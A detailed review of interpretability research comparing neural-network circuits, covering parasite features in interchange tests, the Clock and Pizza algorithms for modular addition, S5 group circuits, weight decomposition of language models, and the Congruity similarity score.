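In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used maps that rotate the whole activation vector and then apply a linear transformation to only two of the new coordinates. A swap replaces one of those two. Sutter and colleagues know of no other work that uses exactly this class of map, but other researchers have used more flexible linear maps.

Sutter and colleagues first trained maps to fit the false rule about gender and verbs. In Pythia-1B, the new maps had strong effects in many layers, and pure rotations had weaker ones. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, swaps using the new maps multiplied the odds of the verb form that the false rule predicts by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best pure rotation. But in GPT-2 Medium, pure rotations did just as well, multiplying the odds by about 13, compared with 12 for the new maps. Sutter and colleagues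 leave open whether the rotations had found parasite features there.

The second task was two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets 99.1% of these sums right. The proposed algorithm has a variable that records whether to carry a one. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so swapping the variable's value from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. Pure rotations had failed to find this variable. The new maps found something that passed the interchange test, most clearly in layer 20.

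This case is more worrying than the false rule, because a researcher might well believe that a language model carries the one. Sutter and colleagues made three checks:

- **Other amounts.** They trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by 1, 2 or any other amount up to 9, instead of by 10. Every version was at least 96.6% accurate, although no sensible method of addition has such a variable.
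- **Ablation.** Removing the two dimensions that the map had found reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%.
- **Position of ordinary activations.** They moved activations across the plane of those two dimensions and recorded how the output changed. Sums with and without a carry formed separate groups, but both groups lay in the region where the answer stayed the same. The direction that changed the answer was perpendicular to the one that separated the groups.

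For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on genuine subject-verb agreement. In that case, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

The false rule is the clearest evidence that a network can respond to swaps as an algorithm predicts without running that algorithm. The case against the carry variable is good but less certain. Success with the other amounts shows that the map could have created the effect, but doesn't prove that it did, and backup components might have compensated for what the ablation removed. Sutter and colleagues add that the model may still have a carry variable in a non-linear form.

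One defence of the test is that nobody would propose a rule linking gender to verb number. Sutter and colleagues accept this and call such a parasite benign. Another is that pure rotations correctly rejected the carry variable. That is a reason to prefer rotations, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem about them and the result in GPT-2 Medium show that they can't be relied on to reject wrong variables.

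### What this means for comparing circuits

When two circuits pass a test for the same algorithm, one result doesn't necessarily support the other, because both tests can give the wrong answer for the same reason. Pythia-1B and Qwen2-1.5B both responded to swaps as if gender determined the verb, but neither model follows that rule.

Something similar could easily happen with a plausible algorithm. Two models that add correctly will probably both have a direction that separates sums by whether they need a carry, and another that raises the answer by ten. A linear map could connect the two directions in each model, and both models would then appear to carry the one even if they used two different methods that don't involve carrying. The same problem occurred with RevNets, where networks trained to run different algorithms each passed the test for the other's algorithm.

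Learning the map on one task and testing it unchanged on another is a stricter comparison, but parasite features could still pass it. Two tasks in the same model may share both the discriminative direction and the steering direction, and the false link between them would then carry over to the second task. Exchanging activations between models has a related weakness if a trained linear map translates them, since that map might also join unrelated directions.

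### Do the remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to restrict the map, and linear maps distinguished the two networks with known algorithms. Researchers can also run the same search on a network with random weights and distrust any class of map that scores well on it. This detects maps that do the task themselves. It would probably miss the parasite features in trained models, because the map relies on steering directions that the model acquired in training. Restriction also makes failures harder to interpret. If one circuit passes with a rotation but another passes only with a RevNet, they may run different algorithms, or the second may store the same variable in a more complicated form.

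**Testing on new inputs** exposed the lookup tables in the untrained IOI model, but it does little to expose parasite features. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on Llama-3.1-8B to make the topic of a review determine its sentiment, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. The training sentences used nouns such as "film" and "dinner", and the test sentences used new nouns, such as "concert" and "banquet", with new adjectives. Swaps between topics still made the target label about 37 times more likely relative to the other label. The map worked on new words because the model does distinguish food from entertainment and does have a direction for sentiment, even though it doesn't use the topic to determine the sentiment.

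Checking that the network normally uses the signal addresses the problem most directly. The usual method is ablation, but it can miss a signal that the network uses if other components compensate. A drop in performance shows that the network needs the ablated dimensions, but not that they play the role the algorithm gives them. For a false rule, such as the one about gender and verbs, there is no normal performance to reduce.

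Looking at where ordinary activations lie avoids some of these difficulties. If the variable is genuine, inputs with different values should lie in regions that produce different outputs before any swap. This is easy to see in a plane, which is partly why Sutter and colleagues limited the linear step to two coordinates. In their 2025 IOI experiments, they swapped half of the model's hidden dimensions at once, which is too many for a simple plot to show a map's effect.

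## What can the weights show that overlap cannot?

An interchange test starts with a proposed algorithm and checks whether a network responds to swaps as the algorithm predicts. In a very small network, researchers can instead derive the algorithm from the weights. They can then compare networks whose circuit diagrams are identical, which counting shared parts can't tell apart. The standard example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

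### Two ways to add on a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. They compared two designs that both have attention heads followed by an MLP block. One learns how much attention to give each token, while the other gives every token the same attention.

Both networks placed the numbers from 0 to 58 on circles. The number *t* sits at the angle *wt*, with coordinates (cos *wt*, sin *wt*), where *w* = 2π*k*/59 and the whole number *k* is the circle's frequency. At frequency 1 the numbers go around the circle in order, and at frequency 17 each number is 17 places past the previous one.

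The network with learned attention seemed to use an algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had already described, called the Clock:

1. Place *a* and *b* on the circle.
2. Multiply their coordinates to find the point at the angle *w*(*a* + *b*). Its horizontal coordinate, for example, is cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*.
3. Compare this point with each candidate answer *c* by taking the dot product with (cos *wc*, sin *wc*). The result is largest when *c* is the right answer.

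The network with constant attention used a different procedure, which Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza:

1. Place *a* and *b* on the circle.
2. Take the average of the two points. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at the angle *w*(*a* + *b*)/2, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line.
3. Double the midpoint's angle. Midpoints for the same sum can lie on opposite sides of the centre, and doubling brings them together, since 10° and 190° become 20° and 380°, which are the same direction.
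4. Compare the result with each candidate, as in the Clock.

The Clock has to multiply its two inputs, which the attention heads can do. The Pizza needs only averages and absolute values. An MLP block can easily compute an absolute value with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

### The trace in the logits

The two algorithms give each candidate *c* slightly different logits:

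$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor in the Pizza's formula is the distance from the midpoint to the centre. At frequency 1, this distance is 1 when *a* = *b* but only about 0.03 when *a* − *b* = 30, because the two numbers are almost opposite each other and their midpoint is close to the centre. Every candidate's logit is then near zero, so the right answer barely stands out.

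Zhong and colleagues found this factor in the network with constant attention. When they kept only one circle in its embeddings, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. With that one circle, the network was right on 32.8% of all pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between *a* and *b*. In the other network, accuracy with one circle did not depend on the difference.

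A second test used gradients, which measure how a small change in each number's embedding affects a logit. In the Pizza algorithm, only the sum of the two embeddings matters, so the same small change to either one has the same effect. The two gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in the constant-attention network and 0.33 in the other network.

Networks need several frequencies partly because a single circle gives the closest wrong answers almost the same logit as the right one. At frequency 1, the numbers next to the right answer get 99.4% of its logit. At frequency 17, those numbers are 104° away from the right answer and get a negative logit, so adding the two circles' logits separates them from it much better than frequency 1 alone.

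The Pizza also needs several frequencies to cover the pairs that each circle handles badly. The constant-attention network mainly used frequencies 3, 17 and 44. The formula gives these values for the extra factor:

| Difference between *a* and *b* | Frequency 3 | Frequency 17 | Frequency 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 26 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

Each circle is nearly useless for one of these differences, but another circle makes up for it. With three circles, the network's accuracy rose to 91.4%, while the Clock network reached 100%.

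### How the MLP block doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues ran every input through the MLP block and confirmed that it doubles the midpoint's angle. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used the weights of a Pizza network with 512 neurons to work out how the block does this.

Each neuron works mainly at one frequency. It has an input phase *φ*, which determines the midpoint directions that activate it, and an output phase, which determines the candidates it favours. The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase. Yip and colleagues recognised this pattern as an approximation of an integral:

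$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c)$$

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve. The neurons' phases are spread roughly evenly, so the rectangles add up to nearly the whole integral, which has the form the Pizza algorithm requires. The angle doubling comes from how the weights into and out of hundreds of neurons fit together, rather than from any single neuron. A circuit diagram doesn't show this because it represents all the neurons as one MLP block.

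Yip and colleagues used the integral to bound the MLP block's error without running all 3,481 pairs of numbers. The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of weights. They found the same pattern in another 150 transformers.

Their analysis also explains why the logits of complete Pizza networks can look more like the Clock's than the formula implies. The networks also use weaker signals at twice each main frequency. Two numbers that are opposite each other on the circle at one frequency coincide at double that frequency, so the weaker signals help with the pairs that the main circle handles badly. Someone who looked only at a complete network's logits might mistake a Pizza for a Clock.

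### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us find a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder limits the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the two sets share only one number.

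This can't work exactly for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate sets instead. A neuron is active when the answer lies in one stretch of its circle. For example, 0, 7 and 14 are close together at frequency 17, because adding 7 moves a number only one place around the circle. Stretches from circles with different frequencies have few numbers in common, and the right answer gets the most support from the active neurons.

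They also prove how many frequencies this takes, assuming that the frequencies are random and that each adds a cosine of the Clock's form to the logits. For modulus 59, their formula implies that five frequencies have at least a 90% chance of putting the right answer's logit ahead of every other by more than a tenth of its own value. The required number grows with the logarithm of the modulus, as did the number they found in trained Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs.

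McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. The comparison is only partly apt, because the Clock and the Pizza, when reduced to one circle, fail on different pairs of numbers.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues defined it, does not occur in practice. They examined the inputs to the MLP neurons at one frequency in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as midpoints do. If attention had already added the angles, the points would lie on a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks of both designs gave very similar results.

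This is good evidence that both kinds of network add the two points before the MLP block. The Clock network's neurons were also most active when *a* and *b* were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the Pizza. But the two designs still differed in the gradients and logits that Zhong and colleagues measured. One of their measures runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right answer's logit depends less on the difference between *a* and *b*. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network, which suggests a large difference of degree.

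The verdict therefore depends on the level of description, and each level supports different predictions.

| Description | Do the two networks match? | What it helps predict |
|---|---|---|
| Adds modulo 59 | Yes | The answers |
| Narrows down the answer using several circles | Yes | How the number of frequencies grows with the modulus |
| Combines *a* and *b* by multiplying or by averaging | Disputed | Which pairs fail when only one circle is left |
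| Uses certain frequencies | Not necessarily, even within one design | Which differences are difficult for a Pizza |

### A dispute about rearranging five objects

A similar dispute arose over groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone. Modular addition is one example, and S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, is another. A network receives two rearrangements, *x* and *y*, and must identify the rearrangement *xy* that combines them. The order of *x* and *y* matters, unlike in addition.

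Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks with one hidden layer solve such tasks with a general version of the Clock. Each element of a group can correspond to a matrix *ρ*, in such a way that multiplying matrices has the same effect as combining elements. Mathematicians call this a representation. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Convert *x* and *y* into the matrices *ρ*(*x*) and *ρ*(*y*).
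2. Multiply them to get *ρ*(*xy*).
3. For each candidate *z*, multiply by the matrix that undoes *z* and add up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is largest if *z* = *xy*, because the product is then the identity matrix, which changes nothing.

In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the total is 2 cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), twice the Clock's logit. For a network trained on S5, totals from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The embeddings used only the 17 of 120 possible dimensions that these two representations need. However, Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how the ReLU neurons multiply matrices.

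Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same task and kind of network and described a process of elimination that uses cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of a group. For example, one coset in S5 contains the 24 rearrangements that move the first object to the third place. A neuron's two inputs cancel out if the answer lies in a particular coset. Otherwise, the neuron can become active and favour the answers outside that coset.

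Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found a structure in the weights that explains both sets of observations. For the main representation of S5, it consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object. The matrix for a rearrangement moves these vectors exactly as the rearrangement moves the objects. The network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, which makes 25 in the simplest case. Together they give each candidate *z* the score

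$$f(z) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} b^{T}\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[v^{T}(b-b')\big]$$

where *b* and *b′* each run through the five vectors, *v* is a fixed direction, and *x*⁻¹ and *y*⁻¹ undo *x* and *y*.

If *z* is right, the matrix in the middle is the identity and leaves every vector in place. The ReLU factor is zero when *b* and *b′* are the same vector, so only pairs of different vectors contribute to the score. If the vectors have length 1, two different ones have a dot product of −1/4, which the minus sign in front turns into an increase in the score. If *z* is wrong, the matrix moves at least one vector *b′* onto a different vector *b*. The dot product of *b* and the moved *b′* is then 1, which lowers the score wherever the ReLU factor is above zero, so the right answer gets the highest score.

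Chughtai and colleagues were right that the weights contain matrices from a representation. Stander and colleagues were also right about the blocks. Each input weight of a neuron depends only on where a rearrangement moves one vector, so it takes at most five values, each shared by a block of 24 rearrangements. Neither observation alone is enough to establish how the neurons work together.

The vectors also explain why networks learn one of S5's two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other, which had been a puzzle. The common one needs five vectors and so at least 25 neurons, while the rare one needs ten vectors and at least 100 neurons.

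### Using a proof as a test

Stander and colleagues supported their account with interventions, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network that could not fit the account. For a stricter test, Wu and colleagues used compact proofs, a method from earlier work by Gross and colleagues. The idea is that if we understand a network, we should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less computation than running it on every input.

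For S5, checking every input means running 14,400 pairs of rearrangements. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that takes a shortcut based on their explanation:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find how far the right answer leads the others in the idealised network. By symmetry, the lead is the same for every pair, so one run is enough.
3. Calculate from the weights how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealised network's.
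4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this possible difference. The real network must get all of them right.

A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee. It only makes the idealised network a poor match, so few or no pairs pass the last step.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every pair. A similar program based on the coset account couldn't guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. The account by Chughtai and colleagues leaves the ReLU step unexplained, and Wu and colleagues couldn't obtain a useful guarantee from it either.

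A failed guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, because the program may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. Wu and colleagues accept that this could be true of their program for the coset account. But when they inspected the networks with poor guarantees for their own explanation, they found that many did depart from it. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors, and in others the direction *v* varied from pair to pair.

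This may be the most useful result for comparing networks. All 100 networks had the same architecture, did the task perfectly, and fit both of the earlier observations about individual neurons. Only the more detailed reading of the weights showed that many did not follow the proposed circuit.

### Multiplication without inverses

The algorithm Chughtai and colleagues proposed needs to undo each candidate answer, but multiplication modulo a composite number often can't be undone. Modulo 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both give 12, so you can't tell from the 12 which number was multiplied by 3.

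Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. They propose that it sorts the numbers into eight classes according to which of these three primes divide them. Within each class, multiplication can be undone. Modulo 15, for example, 3, 6, 9 and 12 form a class in which 6 acts as 1, since multiplying any of the four by 6 leaves it unchanged. Multiplying by 3 then undoes multiplying by 12, because 3 × 12 is 36, which equals 6 modulo 15. The network would first find the class of the answer, then use the algorithm for groups within that class.

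One attention head's pattern followed the boundaries between classes, and the embeddings for each class used only a few frequencies. Formulas based on the proposal explained 71% to 99% of the variance in the logits, depending on the class.

This evidence is weaker than in the S5 case. In Zhong and colleagues' study, the Clock formula explained 75% of the variance in the logits of a Pizza network, so a fit of 71% in the largest class could come from a related but different procedure. Chen and colleagues call their evidence only correlational and leave the MLP block's role in the multiplication to later work.

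### Different weights, same function

Many changes to a network's weights leave its function unchanged, so comparing two networks' weights number by number would be a poor test of whether they compute the same thing. Reordering the neurons in an MLP block doesn't affect its output, and neither does doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights. In the networks that Wu and colleagues studied, the embeddings and the next layer of weights act only as a product, so a change in one can cancel out a change in the other. A fair comparison has to use quantities that such changes don't affect, like this product.

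Chughtai and colleagues found that networks with different random starting weights learned different sets of representations, although they attributed the same general algorithm to all of them. They call this weak universality. Under strong universality, similar training would always produce the same circuits. Two Pizza networks trained on modular addition might have no frequencies in common, so a comparison of their features would find no overlap even though both follow the same steps. Because the modulus, 59, is prime, renumbering the inputs can turn a circle of any frequency into one of frequency 1, which makes the similarity visible.

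Researchers also can't tell from the weights which inputs a network will receive. This matters little in modular addition, where they can list all 3,481 pairs, but nobody can list every text a language model might receive. Researchers still have to run the model to find out what a shared head receives on each task.

### Reading the weights of language models

Nobody has read a large language model's weights as completely as those of these small networks. One approach is to train models that are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The circuits for simple tasks were small enough to understand, but the models were less capable for their size, and Gao and colleagues struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions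 of nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes an automated method that writes a short explanation of when each nonzero weight should be active, then tests that explanation on new data. Researchers hope to apply such methods to the most capable models but have not yet done so.

Another approach splits an ordinary model's weights into simpler parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Each part reads from one direction and writes to another. The researchers trained the parts to add up to the original weight matrices, while requiring that as few as possible matter for any one token. About 10,000 parts were in use across the model, and on average about 205 of them mattered at each token position.

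The parts did not line up with attention heads. One head in the second layer looks like a typical previous-token head because it attends mostly to the preceding token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to two parts, one in the query weights and one in the key weights, both spread across several heads. Removing the interaction between them eliminated attention to recent tokens in every second-layer head that had much of it. If other models are similar, the attention head is often the wrong unit for measuring overlap. Two circuits could use different parts of the same head, or different heads that contain the same part.

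Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one of the parts to change the model's behaviour. The part was active mainly at the start of emoticons, and they changed its output so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects elsewhere. Its success is direct evidence that the part does what they thought, though they admit they chose an easy example. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects.

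The description of the model is far from complete. Using only the parts that supposedly mattered for each token, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The other parts should be safe to remove in any combination, but a long enough search found combinations whose removal drastically changed the output. One circuit of 14 parts correctly predicted a closing bracket on its own, but failed completely when Bushnaq and colleagues restored the most damaging combination of other parts they could find. They also point out that their diagrams show how strongly one part influences another, but not what function connects them. In a Pizza network, the corresponding step doubles the angle, and Yip and colleagues could derive it exactly.

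Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied a related method to larger models, including the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B, though in their main tests they split only one weight matrix per model. They argue that a matrix can be split in many ways and that one can't tell from the weights alone which split matches what the model does. They choose a split by tying each part to a feature in the model's activations on ordinary text. When a language model was asked to pick out the odd example among texts that activate a part, it succeeded 62% of the time for a matrix in Gemma-2-2B. With the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, it succeeded 20% of the time, the same as guessing.

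Cao and colleagues also split the weights of heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. Without using labels from the earlier research, they found parts for detecting duplicate names, for induction, for S-inhibition and for moving names. They then estimated which parts pass information to each other by checking whether one writes in a direction that another reads while both are active. One part of duplicate token head 3.0 and one part of induction head 5.5 feed S-inhibition head 8.6. Comparing parts could show whether two tasks that share head 8.6 also use the same connections within it.

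## Can two models be compared without naming their algorithm?

Neither method can show whether two networks match when one is too large for researchers to read its algorithm from the weights and nobody can propose an algorithm for an interchange test. Sun and Toneva therefore ask only whether two networks share an algorithm, without identifying it. A reliable answer would save a lot of work by letting researchers interpret a small model and apply the result to a large one, or study a simple task in place of a complex one that the model handles in the same way.

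### Comparing sets of networks

Sun and Toneva use "interpretation" to mean an algorithm at a fixed level of description. A network implements an interpretation if the interpretation is a causal abstraction of the network's circuit. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

The comparison uses whole sets of networks because one circuit can fit several algorithms, and several circuits can fit the same algorithm. A single network that fits two interpretations is therefore weak evidence that the interpretations are the same.

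Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva create new ones by altering parts of a network that have no effect on the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. Their intuition is that suitable alterations can make a network look like another that uses the same algorithm.

### The Congruity score

Their procedure, called Congruity, compares networks A and B as follows:

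1. Find the parts of each network that don't affect its performance on the task.
2. Alter some of these parts to make two variants of A (A₁ and A₂) and two variants of B (B₁ and B₂).
3. Run all four variants and record their hidden activations.
4. Add 1 to a running total *s* if A₁ is at least as close to A₂ as it is to B₁.
5. Add 1 to *s* if B₁ is at least as close to B₂ as it is to A₁.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with new variants, for *n* rounds in total, and calculate the score:

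$$C = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

The distance between two variants depends on how well a linear map can turn the activations of one into those of the other:

$$d(A,B) = \max\Big(\min_P \lVert P H_A - H_B\rVert,\ \min_Q \lVert H_A - Q H_B\rVert\Big)$$

*H_A* and *H_B* are the activations of all layers joined together, and *P* and *Q* are linear maps that can't lengthen a vector. The formula takes the larger of the two errors because activations with extra information may predict simpler ones well even if the reverse prediction fails.

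If variants of A and B are interchangeable, A₁ is equally likely to be closer to B₁ or to A₂. Each check then succeeds about half the time, and the score is close to 1. If variants of the same network always resemble each other more than they resemble variants of the other network, both checks always succeed and the score is 0. The table gives made-up results for ten rounds.

| Successes for A | Successes for B | *s*/*n* | Congruity |
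|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 7 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last row shows a flaw in the score. Suppose A's variants are 0.1 apart, B's variants are 1.4 apart, and every variant of A is 1 away from every variant of B. The check for A always succeeds and the check for B always fails, so the networks get a perfect score even though their variants are easy to tell apart. This could happen if the alterations disturb B's activations much more than A's. Reporting the two success rates separately would reveal the problem.

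### Telling sorting from counting

Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on their 600 networks that recognise permutations of the numbers 1 to 10. Some of these networks sort the numbers, and others look for duplicates, which Sun and Toneva call counting.

To build the networks, they wrote each procedure in RASP, a programming language for describing what transformers can compute, and compiled it into a transformer. They then trained new networks to respond as the procedure predicts when internal values are swapped. The networks' embeddings ranged from 32 to 2,048 dimensions.

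Networks that used the same procedure had high congruity. The average was 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The 0.43 may include comparisons of each procedure with itself, in which case the average for different sorting procedures is lower. An intermediate score makes sense for the sorting procedures because they share their main step but check the sorted list in different ways. These results are good evidence that similarity between activations can reflect a shared algorithm even when the networks' architectures differ.

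However, the experiment tested only part of the method, because its variants came from training networks to follow a known program. With an ordinary language model, researchers don't have the program, so they have to make variants by altering parts that don't seem to matter. The experiment gives no evidence that such alterations preserve the algorithm.

### GPT-2 and Pythia

The second test used the IOI task in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside its IOI circuit with those the heads would produce if the names in the sentence were swapped. They compared the variants' activations on 200 sentences.

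Average congruity was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Sun and Toneva conclude that Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B share an interpretation, so researchers need to interpret only the smaller model.

They checked these scores against earlier circuit studies. They interpreted those studies as showing the same circuit in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium and a different one in all the Pythia models. But the details in Merullo and colleagues and Tigges and colleagues don't fit that division well. The table compares two features of the circuits. Copy suppression heads are the Pythia counterpart of negative movers.

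| Model | Name that the negative mover or copy suppression heads lower | Duplicate token heads in the circuit? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | The right name | Yes |
| GPT-2 Medium | The wrong name | Yes |
| Pythia-160M | The wrong name | No |
| Larger Pythia models, up to 2.8B | The wrong name | Yes |

All of these models match at the level of the three broad steps, so congruity between the families should be high. At a finer level, two differences don't follow family lines. GPT-2 Medium lowers names more like Pythia than like GPT-2 small, which matters because the negative mover had a larger effect on GPT-2 Medium's logit difference than any other head. Pythia-160M also differs from the larger Pythia models, although Sun and Toneva treat them as equivalent.

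The families may instead differ because of how they were trained. Tigges and colleagues point out that the Pythia models share an architecture and training setup, including data. This could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. A better test would include two models from one family with different algorithms, or two models from different families with the same algorithm.

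Contrary to the pattern, Pythia-160M had high congruity with GPT-2 Medium, as did Pythia-410M with GPT-2 Small. Sun and Toneva suggest that similar name mover heads might explain this, but they did not test the idea.

Sun and Toneva also used Congruity to compare how GPT-2 names a word's part of speech after a few examples with how it predicts the next token in ordinary text. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. It was clearly higher for punctuation that ends a sentence and for closing brackets and quotation marks, but no higher for articles and prepositions. They had expected this because they consider those punctuation marks more dependent on grammar. The result for brackets is hard to interpret because, as they note, a one-layer model can predict a closing bracket with a simple rule that links it to an earlier token, and such a rule has little to do with identifying parts of speech.

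### What can researchers safely alter?

To measure congruity, researchers need a reliable list of components that don't matter. Sun and Toneva argue that making this list is easier than finding a minimal circuit, because researchers only have to identify individual components they can remove without affecting performance.

But components that are unimportant individually may be important together. In GPT-2 small, for example, the backup name movers do little until the ordinary name movers are removed. Altering many such components at once could change the algorithm while the model still answers correctly. On the DoubleIO prompts, the IOI circuit also behaved differently in isolation than within the full model, so heads outside an accepted circuit can affect how the model chooses a name.

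The choice of alterations also determines the level of description. Sun and Toneva prove in several ways that a comparison needs a fixed level. One proof describes each network as a single box. Another takes two circuits with the same outputs and builds a larger network that runs both side by side and averages their results. Each circuit is then a valid abstraction of the larger network, even if the two have no steps in common. A third proof uses a spare component in each circuit. A single real number can encode any number of others, so this component can store all the other circuit's intermediate values, which makes each circuit a translation of the other.

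Researchers who use Congruity don't specify a level for the comparison. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the result depends entirely on which alterations are allowed. Allowing only changes that preserve every step gives a detailed comparison, while allowing any change that preserves the answers compares only behaviour. It may be hard to tell where a given set of ablations falls between these extremes.

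The size of the alterations also matters. Suppose two networks are a distance of 1 apart. If the variants of each network are only 0.2 apart, they will almost always be closer to each other than to the other network, and congruity will be near 0. More drastic alterations could bring the score close to 1. Repeating the comparison with milder and stronger alterations would show how much the score depends on their size.

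### Do the theorems support the method?

Sun and Toneva also prove limits on how far apart two algorithms can be, given the distance between two networks' activations. They measure the distance between algorithms by finding the implementation of either one that is farthest from any implementation of the other. The main conditions are:

- The two networks give similar outputs.
- In every layer, a linear map can approximately predict the network's output from its activations, and its activations from its output.
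- A small change to a circuit causes at most a proportional change in its activations.
- The distance between two implementations depends only on features that their activations approximately reveal.

The second condition is demanding, because early layers usually contain a lot of information that is absent from the output.

The upper limit is the sum of the distance between the activations, several error terms, and the spread of each algorithm. An algorithm's spread is the greatest distance between any two of its implementations. The limit also holds only if at least one implementation of B's algorithm in A's architecture has activations that meet the second condition. If each algorithm has a spread of 5, the limit is above 10 even when the activations are identical. Similar activations therefore guarantee similar algorithms only if each algorithm's implementations are close together. Sun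 and Toneva say that the spread was substantial in the permutation experiment because the larger networks had many parts that the algorithm didn't need.

The lower limit should guarantee that very different activations imply different algorithms:

$$D \ge \frac{d(A,B) - (\delta_A + \delta_B + \Delta)}{K + 1}$$

*D* is the distance between the algorithms, *δ_A* and *δ_B* are the errors allowed by the second condition, *Δ* is the largest allowed difference between the networks' outputs, and *K* is the largest factor by which the activations can magnify a change in the circuit. The same paper also proves that *d*(*A*,*B*) is never larger than *δ_A* + *δ_B* + *Δ*, so the right-hand side is never above zero. Since a distance can't be negative, the limit rules nothing out.

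This follows from the second condition. If each network's activations are nearly a linear function of its output, two networks with similar outputs must have similar activations, whatever algorithms they use. Congruity could still detect differences, because it depends on which of two distances is smaller rather than on how large they are, but the limit doesn't explain why it would.

Another theorem gives a minimum for how often the checks in steps 4 and 5 succeed. This minimum depends on a tolerance that can be any positive number. With a large enough tolerance, the minimum is 100% for any pair of networks, including pairs with the same algorithm, for which the checks should succeed only half the time. The theorem therefore can't be right as stated. The argument works if the distance between the algorithms exceeds the spread by at least twice the tolerance, but Sun and Toneva do not require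 this.

The case for Congruity therefore rests mainly on the permutation experiment.

### Similar activations, different uses

Even if researchers choose the right variants, two networks can store the same information and use it differently. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied this in networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps, which are simple enough that researchers can describe every perfect solution to a task. Changing only the output weights of such a network changes what it computes but not its hidden activations.

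Two networks can also compute the same function even if a linear map predicts one's activations poorly from the other's. One network's activations may carry information about the input that its output weights don't use, and a linear map can't recover this information from activations that lack it. In Braun and colleagues' simulations, how well one network's activations predicted another's depended more on whether they carried such extra information than on whether the networks computed the same function.

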